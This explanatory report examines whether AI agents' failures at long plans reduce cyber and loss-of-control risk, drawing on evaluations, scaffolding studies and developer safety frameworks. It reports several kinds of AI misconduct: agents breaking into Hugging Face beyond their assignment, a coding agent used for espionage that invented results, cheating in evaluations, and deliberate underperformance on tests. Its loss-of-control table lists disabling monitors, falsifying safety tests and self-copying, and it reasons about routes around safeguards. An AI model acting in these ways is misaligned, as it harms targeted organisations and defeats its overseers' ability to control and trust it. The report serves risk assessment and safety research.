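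The evidence has gaps. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they say such agents are often unreliable. They also found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents being studied and how much distracted them.

### Do automatic checks keep agents on course?

One explanation for this mixed record is that agents hold a plan better when software can check their results.

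| Project | What people did | What could be checked | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat proof | Suggested priorities | Every proof, by Lean | Finished |
| C compiler | Wrote the tests and improved them when agents got stuck | Most of the work, by tests and comparison with GCC | Built Linux, with some gaps |
| Project Vend, phase one | Haggled with the agent and misled it | Cash and stock, but not whether a decision was wise | Lost money |
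| AI Village puzzle game | Set the goal | Whether the game ran, but popularity only slowly | Mostly spent on bugs |
| Hugging Face break-in | Meant to keep the agents apart | Individual steps, but not how the test would be scored | Days of coordinated work on a false assumption |

This explanation fits the two clearest successes, which had the best checks. It also fits the compiler project, where the same agents started making progress again once they had a test that showed which files were at fault. However, the new test also let them divide up the work, which may have mattered just as much. METR's finding that models did worse on work that no program can grade fits the explanation too.

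But checks alone weren't enough to keep agents on course. The agents in the early Fermat attempts also had Lean and still lost track of the project, and the vending agents of 2025 went off course even though they could look up their balance at any time. Checks on the final result weren't strictly necessary either, since the Hugging Face agents kept up their effort for days without knowing how the scoring worked.

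These cases better fit a narrower claim, that a good check stops a false belief from spreading. An agent that wrongly thinks it has proved a lemma finds out when Lean rejects the proof. A vending agent that wrongly thought its stock had arrived got an error that didn't explain the mistake, and it based everything it did afterwards on a wrong explanation. But these checks don't show what work remains, so a long project also needs a reliable shared record.

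Other differences between the projects could explain much of the pattern. The shop and the puzzle game used models from 2025, while the compiler and the proof used newer ones. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens of output, far more than most projects can afford. Claudius also had customers who enjoyed tricking it. Success is easier to recognise in mathematics than in shopkeeping, because nobody knows how much a perfectly run shop in Anthropic's lunchroom would have earned.

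Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by repeating one project, such as the compiler, with the same model, budget and notes, but letting the agents see their test results in only half the runs. Hidden tests would show which compilers were better. To find out whether the agents had kept to their plan, the researchers would also need to count how often the agents repeated finished work or did work unrelated to the goal.

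Repeated trials matter because companies choose which projects to publicise. Anthropic says that "a number of" attempts at the Fermat proof failed, but not how many. If a company tried ten projects that each had a 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success to announce. Even when nobody hides any failures, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Likewise, one badly run shop doesn't show that agents can't run shops. Astra's five simulated years with a vending machine are therefore better evidence of reliability than the Fermat proof, although the proof is a far more impressive achievement.

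## Does the failure lie in the model or in the test set-up?

In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI ran leading models on the same cyber tasks with different token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated the models, because the test's token limit was holding them back.

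A capable model can fail because it gets too few attempts, because the task is faulty or ambiguous, or because its scaffold is weak. Evaluators can check for each of these problems, and until they have, a failed run is poor evidence about the model's planning.

### Too small a token budget

The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs to do it. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

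A low token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's cyber time horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Errors in the human completion times, by contrast, barely affect the doubling time.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, reports that many older models stopped improving early when given larger inference budgets, because they tracked state badly, planned poorly and didn't recover from failures. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. So a small budget can hide planning ability, but a large one mainly helps a model that already plans fairly well.

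To check the budget, an evaluator can see whether success is still rising at the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use this measure:

growth at the limit = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Growth in a model's success rate can be measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, with anything below 1 treated as a plateau. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, growth is about 10 points, so the token limit is too low. All ten models examined on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

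More tokens don't always help much. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on a software benchmark, while going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on difficult mathematics problems. When extra tokens barely raise scores, the cause may also lie outside the model, such as a time limit or a scaffold that loses information.

Irregular suggests a second check, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 20 runs with a limit of $5 per run cost $90 in total and produce 3 successes, or $30 per success. With a $20 limit, they cost $240 and produce 12, or $20 per success. With a $100 limit, they cost $840 and produce 14, or $60 per success, because most of the extra money goes to runs that still fail. The $20 limit gives the lowest cost per success, but it misses two successes that a well-funded attacker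 could afford.

### Too few attempts

A model with a 45% chance of succeeding at a task will fail five times in a row about one time in 20, so five failures are weak evidence that a model can't do the task. Thirty failures in a row are much stronger evidence, because they make a success rate above about 10% unlikely.

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is:

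pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 75%. Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench results for 1, 10 and 30 attempts, so readers can see both how reliable the model is and how much extra attempts help.

The relevant figure depends on whether an attacker can start again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes settings that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, from settings where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a live network. An attacker can easily retry in the first kind but may get only one chance in the second.

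One study tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no outside help. The agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, solved 58% of 36 puzzles from a high-school security contest on a single attempt. Eight GPU-hours, costing less than $36, raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. More attempts and more actions per attempt both helped, though agents often used up the extra actions repeating the same command. Letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best.

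The 40% improvement compares several attempts with one, so it partly measures the benefit of retrying. If every puzzle had the same 58% chance of being solved on each attempt, trying each one twice would have solved 82% of them. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the agent needed more than a second try, but the result doesn't show that the model became 40% better at planning.

More attempts don't substitute for a larger token budget either. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting tokens among several short attempts helped most with question answering and least in environments that keep their state, where most long tasks take place. They count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five attempts succeed, so that a single lucky success doesn't count.

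### A faulty or ambiguous task

Agents sometimes fail a task because it is impossible. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 puzzles in their collection because nobody could solve them as supplied, and Anthropic left out 3 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of implementation difficulties.

Evaluators can check the test set-up by solving each task through the intended route, in the same environment the agent will use, and repeating this whenever the software changes. They should then read the transcripts for any task that every model fails.

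Ambiguity is harder to judge, because a broad brief isn't necessarily a fault in the test. A real attacker also has to decide where to look. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the models solved 9 of 10 challenges when they had a specific target. With a broader brief they did worse, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Running both versions shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the problem. If the models do as well with the broad brief once it states more clearly what counts as success, the original wording caused the difference.

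Faulty tasks can also produce false successes. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who reads just the failed transcripts will correct only the errors that lower a score.

### A weak scaffold

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model they tried when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In another scaffold, OpenInterpreter, the same model never confirmed a usable weakness in any target. Claude Code did just as badly with OpenAI's o4-mini in place of Sonnet, so neither the model nor the scaffold was enough alone.

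Evaluators can check for a weak scaffold by running the same model in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, tools and budget. Starace (2026) came close to this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6.

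Even this careful comparison had set-up problems. A software fault crashed some of the Claude runs, and counting those crashes as wrong answers would have halved the gap for Opus to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, so the better results of the other two can't be attributed to their structure alone.

Other comparisons found smaller effects on success. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that the developers' own scaffolds did not seem to beat METR's default ones for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. Under a tight token limit, a difference that large in token use could easily lead to different success rates.

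The same study found that each scaffold had its own typical way of failing with either of two models. For example, runs in one scaffold tended to end in idle loops. Researchers who read transcripts from only that scaffold might blame the model for the loops.

### CHECKMATE

Wang and colleagues noticed that Claude Code often dropped a promising approach halfway through, repeated work or jumped to something unrelated. They built CHECKMATE, which moves much of the planning from the language model to a classical planner, a program that works by explicit logical rules.

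The planner holds the goal, a list of known facts about the target and a library of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which become true afterwards. The planner uses this information to work out which actions are possible now. The model ranks them, carries out the top-ranked one and translates the result into new facts for the planner. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of actions.

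A classical planner needs every action's effects specified in advance, which is impossible when a tester is still discovering what the target contains. CHECKMATE can leave an effect blank until the model has the result. The planner's record doesn't depend on the model's context window, so untried options stay on the list.

Wang and colleagues tested CHECKMATE on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications and report that it improved the success rate by over 20% compared with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5. On 20 tasks that both systems could do, CHECKMATE cost 53% less and took 54% less time. When they ran each task three times, CHECKMATE succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on only 75% of tasks.

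These tasks were short, taking CHECKMATE about eight minutes on average, and each targeted a single application. The results are good evidence that an external planner makes an agent steadier, but they don't show that it would do so across a large network.

### The Verify-Backtrack Loop

A lighter approach leaves the planning to the model but makes it keep its goals in order. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal at the top.

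Whenever the model takes up a goal, an action fails or the situation changes materially, the model has to check whether the current goal still serves the whole task and whether it is possible right now. If a prerequisite is missing, the agent puts it on top of its stack of goals and deals with it first. If the goal no longer serves the task, the agent removes it and returns to the parent goal. After two failures in a row, the model also has to diagnose the cause as a missing prerequisite, a poor division of the task into subgoals, a temporary fault or a dead end.

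In one test, the agent had to settle the costs of a shared dinner through a payments app. It tried to look up a contact but got an error because it hadn't logged in.

| What happened | Goals on the stack, bottom first |
| --- | --- |
| The agent started the task | Settle the dinner |
| The contact search failed, and the model judged the goal useful but blocked | Settle the dinner; log in |
| The agent logged in and removed the finished goal | Settle the dinner |
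| It sent the requests and the payment | None |

The run passed all ten checks. With an ordinary loop, the same model passed one check. It kept making unauthorised calls and badly formed login attempts until it ran out of steps.

This obstacle needed an extra goal, but the withdrawn conversion tool in the database example would need a return to the parent goal. If the current goal were "convert batch 13 with the company's tool", the model should diagnose a dead end and return to "move the records", where it could choose to write its own script. This would change only the plan, so the 12,000 records already moved would stay where they are.

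The table compares success rates with the ordinary loop and with the Verify-Backtrack Loop. The tasks are errands across simulated apps in AppWorld, text-based household chores in ALFWorld, and school-level experiments in ScienceWorld.

| Model | AppWorld (harder set) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
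| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

Some of the gain may come from extra computation. On the harder AppWorld tasks, Qwen used about twice as many tokens per attempt with the new loop, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary loop with an equal number of tokens. But a stack doesn't always help. When they removed the diagnosis step, GPT-4o's success rate on the easier AppWorld tasks fell to 39%, below its 49% with no stack.

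### Who is doing the planning?

When outside structure improves an agent's results, the model may be unable to plan, or its usual set-up may just be poor. Which explanation fits depends largely on what the structure contains. CHECKMATE specifies in advance which actions make others possible, which is a good part of planning a penetration test, so its success suggests that Sonnet 4.5 lacked something the structure supplied. The Verify-Backtrack Loop contains no knowledge of payments or logins. It only makes the model answer questions it could have asked itself, so the gain seems more likely to reflect an ability that the ordinary loop failed to bring out.

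(Someone could reply that knowing when to ask those questions is part of planning. That is fair, but it is a much smaller deficit than being unable to answer them.)

A comparison by Wang and colleagues helps separate the model's failures from those of the test set-up. On 20 tasks, Claude Code had a median cost of $1.43. This fell to $1.11 when the model kept its own structured plan in a file, to $0.86 when it could search a library of specialist tools, and to $0.56 with CHECKMATE. The model's own plan therefore achieved a little over a third of CHECKMATE's saving, and information about tools achieved about two-thirds. These shares are rough because costs varied a lot between tasks, but much of CHECKMATE's advantage seems to come from knowledge rather than planning.

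Scaffolding that makes up for a skill a model lacks should matter less as models improve, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2025, Anthropic reported that no model it tested could complete an attack on any of ten simulated networks without Incalmo, a toolkit that handles technical details for the model. With Incalmo, models succeeded at least partly on nine. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on some networks without the toolkit.

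Structure that organises the work hasn't become redundant in the same way. The Verify-Backtrack Loop helped DeepSeek-V3.2 much less than the weaker Qwen model on AppWorld, but about as much on ScienceWorld and more on ALFWorld. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found that Opus 4.7 gained more from structure on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did. Models in structured scaffolds also recovered from errors more often on those questions. But Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, so a scaffold that required a plan may have replaced thinking that Opus would normally do by itself.

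None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or its successors. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 still needed an external record of the project, so very long projects probably benefit from structure even with strong models.

### RAND's two studies

When a study changes the model and the set-up together, the result can be dramatic but hard to explain. AISI commissioned RAND, a research institute, to find out whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not.

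The chatbots made little measurable difference. Novices with AI completed the easiest of three attack exercises 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, and for technically trained participants the difference was 5 points. But the differences in completing whole exercises were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. The chatbots refused requests from half of the participants who had AI.

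In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

Despite the title, no novices took part in the second study. The researchers typed the prompts themselves and inferred that a novice could do the same. That inference is plausible, but a novice might not notice a hung process or know what to do about it.

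The comparison also can't show whether the improvement came from newer models or from letting the AI act instead of advising a person. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would help answer that, as would giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots. In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, so not every run had a clean start. Rebuilding the target before each run would prevent this.

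### What an evaluation should report

A reader can't tell a weak model from a weak test without at least the following.

| What to report | What it helps to rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on tokens, actions, time and money | An agent that ran out of budget |
| The scaffold, its tools and how it shortens old text, with a second scaffold for comparison | A failure caused by the software around the model |
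| Attempts and successes for each task | A lucky success or an unlucky failure |
| How many transcripts people read, both passes and fails, and what they found | Impossible tasks and cheating |
| Success at several budgets, including half the limit | A score that was still rising when the test stopped |

Evaluators can report results at several token budgets without extra runs. A run with a 50-million-token limit also shows whether the agent had succeeded by 5 million or 25 million tokens, provided it wasn't pacing itself to a limit it knew about.

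Repeated attempts cost more, but the added cost is modest for short tasks. AISI reports an average cost of about $10 per run at its 50-million-token limit. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its capture-the-flag suite would therefore cost about $3,550 per model.

Very long tasks are expensive to repeat. A billion tokens would cost about $2,300 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, and a week-long task may need several billion. Thirty attempts at one such task could cost more than $200,000, so evaluators will probably have the fewest attempts on the tasks where they most need to know whether an agent can keep to its plan.

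## How much should planning failure count in judging risk?

An AI agent that can't carry out a whole attack by itself seems to pose little risk of doing so. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a general version of this argument as a rule. A model that reaches none of the company's capability levels is acceptable to develop and deploy, because it shouldn't have the abilities that severe harm requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly says that a developer's first case against the risk of AI sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations".

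Planning failure deserves some weight in judging risk, but much less than it did at the start of 2026. It is still a reason to worry less about a weak model working alone, but it offers little reassurance about a model that a skilled person is directing, or about harms that take only a few steps.

### The argument and its premises

Applied to cyberattacks, the argument has four premises:

1. Serious harm requires a long operation with many dependent steps.
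2. The model fails to complete such operations in tests.
3. Attackers won't get more out of the model than the evaluators did.
4. This will remain true for as long as people can use the model.

If all four hold, the model poses limited risk of causing serious harm autonomously. The conclusion doesn't cover harm that people cause with the model's help.

The first premise is true of many attacks but not all. A working exploit for an unknown flaw in common software is dangerous even if people plan the rest of the operation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) distinguishes long, stealthy campaigns from short, aggressive ones, which presumably need less planning.

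The second was well supported until the spring of 2026, but it is now false for the strongest models on undefended ranges. The third is doubtful because token budgets and scaffolds change results so much. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it.

### A person can supply the plan

The attackers behind the largely automated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 built software around a commercial coding agent and disguised its tasks as defensive testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent targeted roughly thirty organisations and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

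The agent often overstated its findings or invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. An invented password could end the run in a test of the agent alone, where no one checks its work.

A little supervision can make a large difference. Take the earlier example of an agent that gets 95% of steps right, repairs nothing and finishes a 32-step attack 19% of the time. Now suppose a person checks its work after every eight steps and lets it try each stretch up to three times. A single try at a stretch succeeds 66% of the time, and at least one of three tries succeeds 96% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 86% of the time, and the person never has to check more than twelve times. (This assumes that the person recognises every mistake and that failed tries do no lasting damage.)

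Not everyone can provide that supervision. In RAND's randomised trial, 2025 chatbots made little measurable difference to what people could do. Planning help is probably most valuable to attackers who are already skilled and short of time.

That limit may be weakening. In a June 2026 study of real misuse, Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic says the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well because AI can now link many parts of an attack.

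### An attacker can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts in April. At that rate, an agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At a 10% rate, the chance is 65%. In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished a 32-step simulated network once in ten attempts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten.

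On a real network, a failed attempt may alert defenders, who can then close the route. If d is the chance that a failure does this, the formula becomes:

p × (1 − q^k) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − d)

Here q is the chance that an attempt fails without alerting anyone. The table shows the effect on ten attempts that each have a 30% chance of success.

| Chance that a failure alerts defenders | Chance of success within ten attempts |
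| --- | --- |
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Failures can also share a cause. If an agent always breaks into three networks out of ten and never into the other seven, its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts on the same network are no more likely to succeed than one. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task usually ended the same way, which suggests that real agents fall between this case and one where each attempt is fully independent.

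Shared causes of failure protect a particular company better than they protect companies in general. An attacker who will accept any victim can try ten different networks and expect to get into three. The model's provider may notice such a campaign, as Anthropic did in September 2025. But when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, there is no provider to notice.

### Test results go out of date

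In March 2026, Britain's NCSC reported that no public model could finish its simulated attack on a company. Over eighteen months, though, the best models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of it, and a full attempt cost about £65. In April, AISI reported the first complete runs of The Last Ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had its only complete run in July, about three months later.

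Scores on separate puzzles had also risen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

A safety margin can therefore disappear within months. Suppose the longest cyber task a model completes reliably is a quarter as long as the attack evaluators fear. If that task length doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a new model will reliably complete tasks as long as the attack in about nine months.

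Developers can test each new model before they release it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model if someone later finds a scaffold that makes it more capable.

### What the ranges leave out

The best case for still giving weight to what agents can't do is that real attackers face demands most ranges don't test: they have to stay hidden, cope with defenders who respond, and succeed before they are locked out. In March, the NCSC found that AI agents' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that the campaigns seen so far had exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI didn't yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security.

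GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, but no security team was responding to the attacks. If a team stopped nine in ten attempts, the success rate would be about 10%.

These are good reasons not to treat a range score as a real-world success rate. But they don't show that the models would fail against real defenders, because hardly anyone has tested the strongest models against them. The NCSC's remark about noise also predates the Astra models, although their mediocre evasion scores in Irregular's tests are consistent with it. Despite the gaps in the test, the NCSC said after the Zero Energy results that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports.

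### How the Astra models became Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

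- **Exploits:** it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- **Whole attacks:** it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Only the condition about whole attacks clearly requires long planning. A model can therefore be Critical while still failing at complete operations.

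OpenAI's ratings rose quickly. In December 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

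On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The evidence in that announcement was about exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws.

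In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

The announcement didn't include a test of a complete attack on an organisation, so planning seems to have had little to do with the rating. Earlier models' failures at long operations were therefore a poor reason for reassurance. Irregular found that month that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is evidence about whole attacks but doesn't undermine the evidence about exploits.

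Zero Energy is closer to a test of whole attacks, since the agents received only a broad goal and had to work out the steps themselves. AISI says the result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. The result is strong evidence that they can plan an attack, but weaker evidence about hardened targets, because there was no security team and a router was misconfigured.

The definition may change. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

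### What Anthropic and Google require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no cyber threshold. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document with its own tiers that it wrote to comply with a transparency law. The scaling policy does cover AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". That description includes planning, but the policy doesn't specify how to test for it.

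Earlier versions came closer to a direct test. They specified tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and included a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had decided that replication at the level it first considered didn't require its next set of safeguards.

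A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. It can do so even if a person does the planning, so the threshold avoids one weakness of the argument from inability.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | Autonomy threshold | Does it test planning directly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
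| OpenAI | Exploits or whole attacks, without human help | Tiers that rise to long autonomous operation | It names end-to-end attacks but sets no test |
| Anthropic | None in its scaling policy | Goal-directed operation and subterfuge in high-stakes settings | No |
| Google | Enough help to cause additional severe harm | Stealth and awareness of its situation | No |

None of these thresholds specifies how long an operation a model must complete or how often it must succeed. That has an advantage, since a fixed test of two-to-eight-hour tasks would be far too easy for the best models of late 2026. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing how much a failed operation counted when a developer judged a model to be below the threshold.

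### Loss of control

OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Some ways this could happen require an agent to follow a plan for weeks, while others could take only minutes. The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| What the agent does | How long it must stay on course |
| --- | --- |
| Switches off a monitor | Minutes |
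| Falsifies the result of one safety test | Minutes to hours |
| Hides a flaw in one piece of code | Hours |
| Copies itself to outside computers and gets itself running | Hours to days |
| Earns money and rents computers while people try to stop it | Weeks or more |
| Influences how several successor models are trained | Months |

Planning failure offers real protection against an agent that has to support itself. Such an agent would face many of the problems of running a shop while people tried to shut the agent down. OpenAI's highest loss-of-control tier, which the company calls exploratory, describes a model that can gain resources despite active countermeasures and avoid detection while following detailed plans.

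Planning failure offers little protection against harmful actions that take only a few steps. In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned that AI systems used inside AI companies could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. An agent that already has access to the code may need only one unnoticed change to do this.

Repetition also raises the risk when there is no attacker. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 10,000, a company that makes 10,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one such event.

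Even the longest scenarios may not require a single agent to stay focused on the goal from start to finish. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept working toward a shared goal for days by leaving messages for one another, although individual agents came and went.

Woodward and Rogoyski see that break-in mainly as a failure of containment. They argue that the models did what they had been told to do and that OpenAI hadn't reliably enforced any limits. This account is incomplete, because METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment. But Woodward and Rogoyski are right that containment matters in practice, since proper isolation would have stopped the agents however well they planned.

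### Better recovery cuts both ways

An agent that recovers well is more useful because it finishes more jobs. It may also be more dangerous, because some of the obstacles it meets are safeguards. Suppose there are ten possible ways around a safeguard, and each has an independent 5% chance of working. An agent that tries only one gets past the safeguard 5% of the time, while an agent that tries all ten gets past it about 40% of the time.

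Recovery can also prevent harm. An agent that notices it has deleted the wrong files may be able to restore them. A good planner can recognise when an action has been refused and look for a permitted alternative. Whether better recovery makes an agent safer depends largely on whether the agent treats the limits on its actions as part of the task.

When the user is the attacker, a model that recovers better from failures gives them more help unless it refuses. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such requests each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. Real requests aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences besides refusals, but a high refusal rate alone doesn't stop a persistent attacker.

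Developers also rely on monitoring. OpenAI's monitors check Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. But InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to Astra's system card, this text has become substantially less useful for monitoring. Astra is therefore harder to supervise in one of the main ways that could make up for its greater ability.

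### When inability is good evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on the model being unable to cause a harm, it should identify something specific that the model can't do and that every route to the harm requires. "It plans badly" is too vague, since a person or a better scaffold may make up for the poor planning.

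Evaluators then need to try to overcome the weakness. They could give the agent a correct plan, an accurate record of its progress and occasional human advice, and raise the token budget until the success rate stops rising. If the agent still fails, an attacker is less likely to get better results from it.

Failure counts alone aren't enough to judge risk. After n failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n. Keeping an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts below 5% would require a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt. Showing that would take nearly 6,000 consecutive failures, which would cost about $1 million at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

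Evidence that failures share a cause takes much less work to gather. If the agent always fails because it lacks the same essential skill, evaluators can test that skill directly, and an attacker gains little from repeating the attempt. The safety case should have an expiry date that reflects how fast models are improving, and evaluators should repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its access changes.

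In tests of autonomy risk, a model may fail on purpose. Even OpenAI's lowest loss-of-control tier includes models that can recognise a test when prompted and can underperform when told to. Evaluators therefore need evidence that the model was trying, such as consistent results on similar tasks that don't look like safety tests.

Anthropic has already found it hard to judge risk by what a model cannot do. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. For that reason, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.
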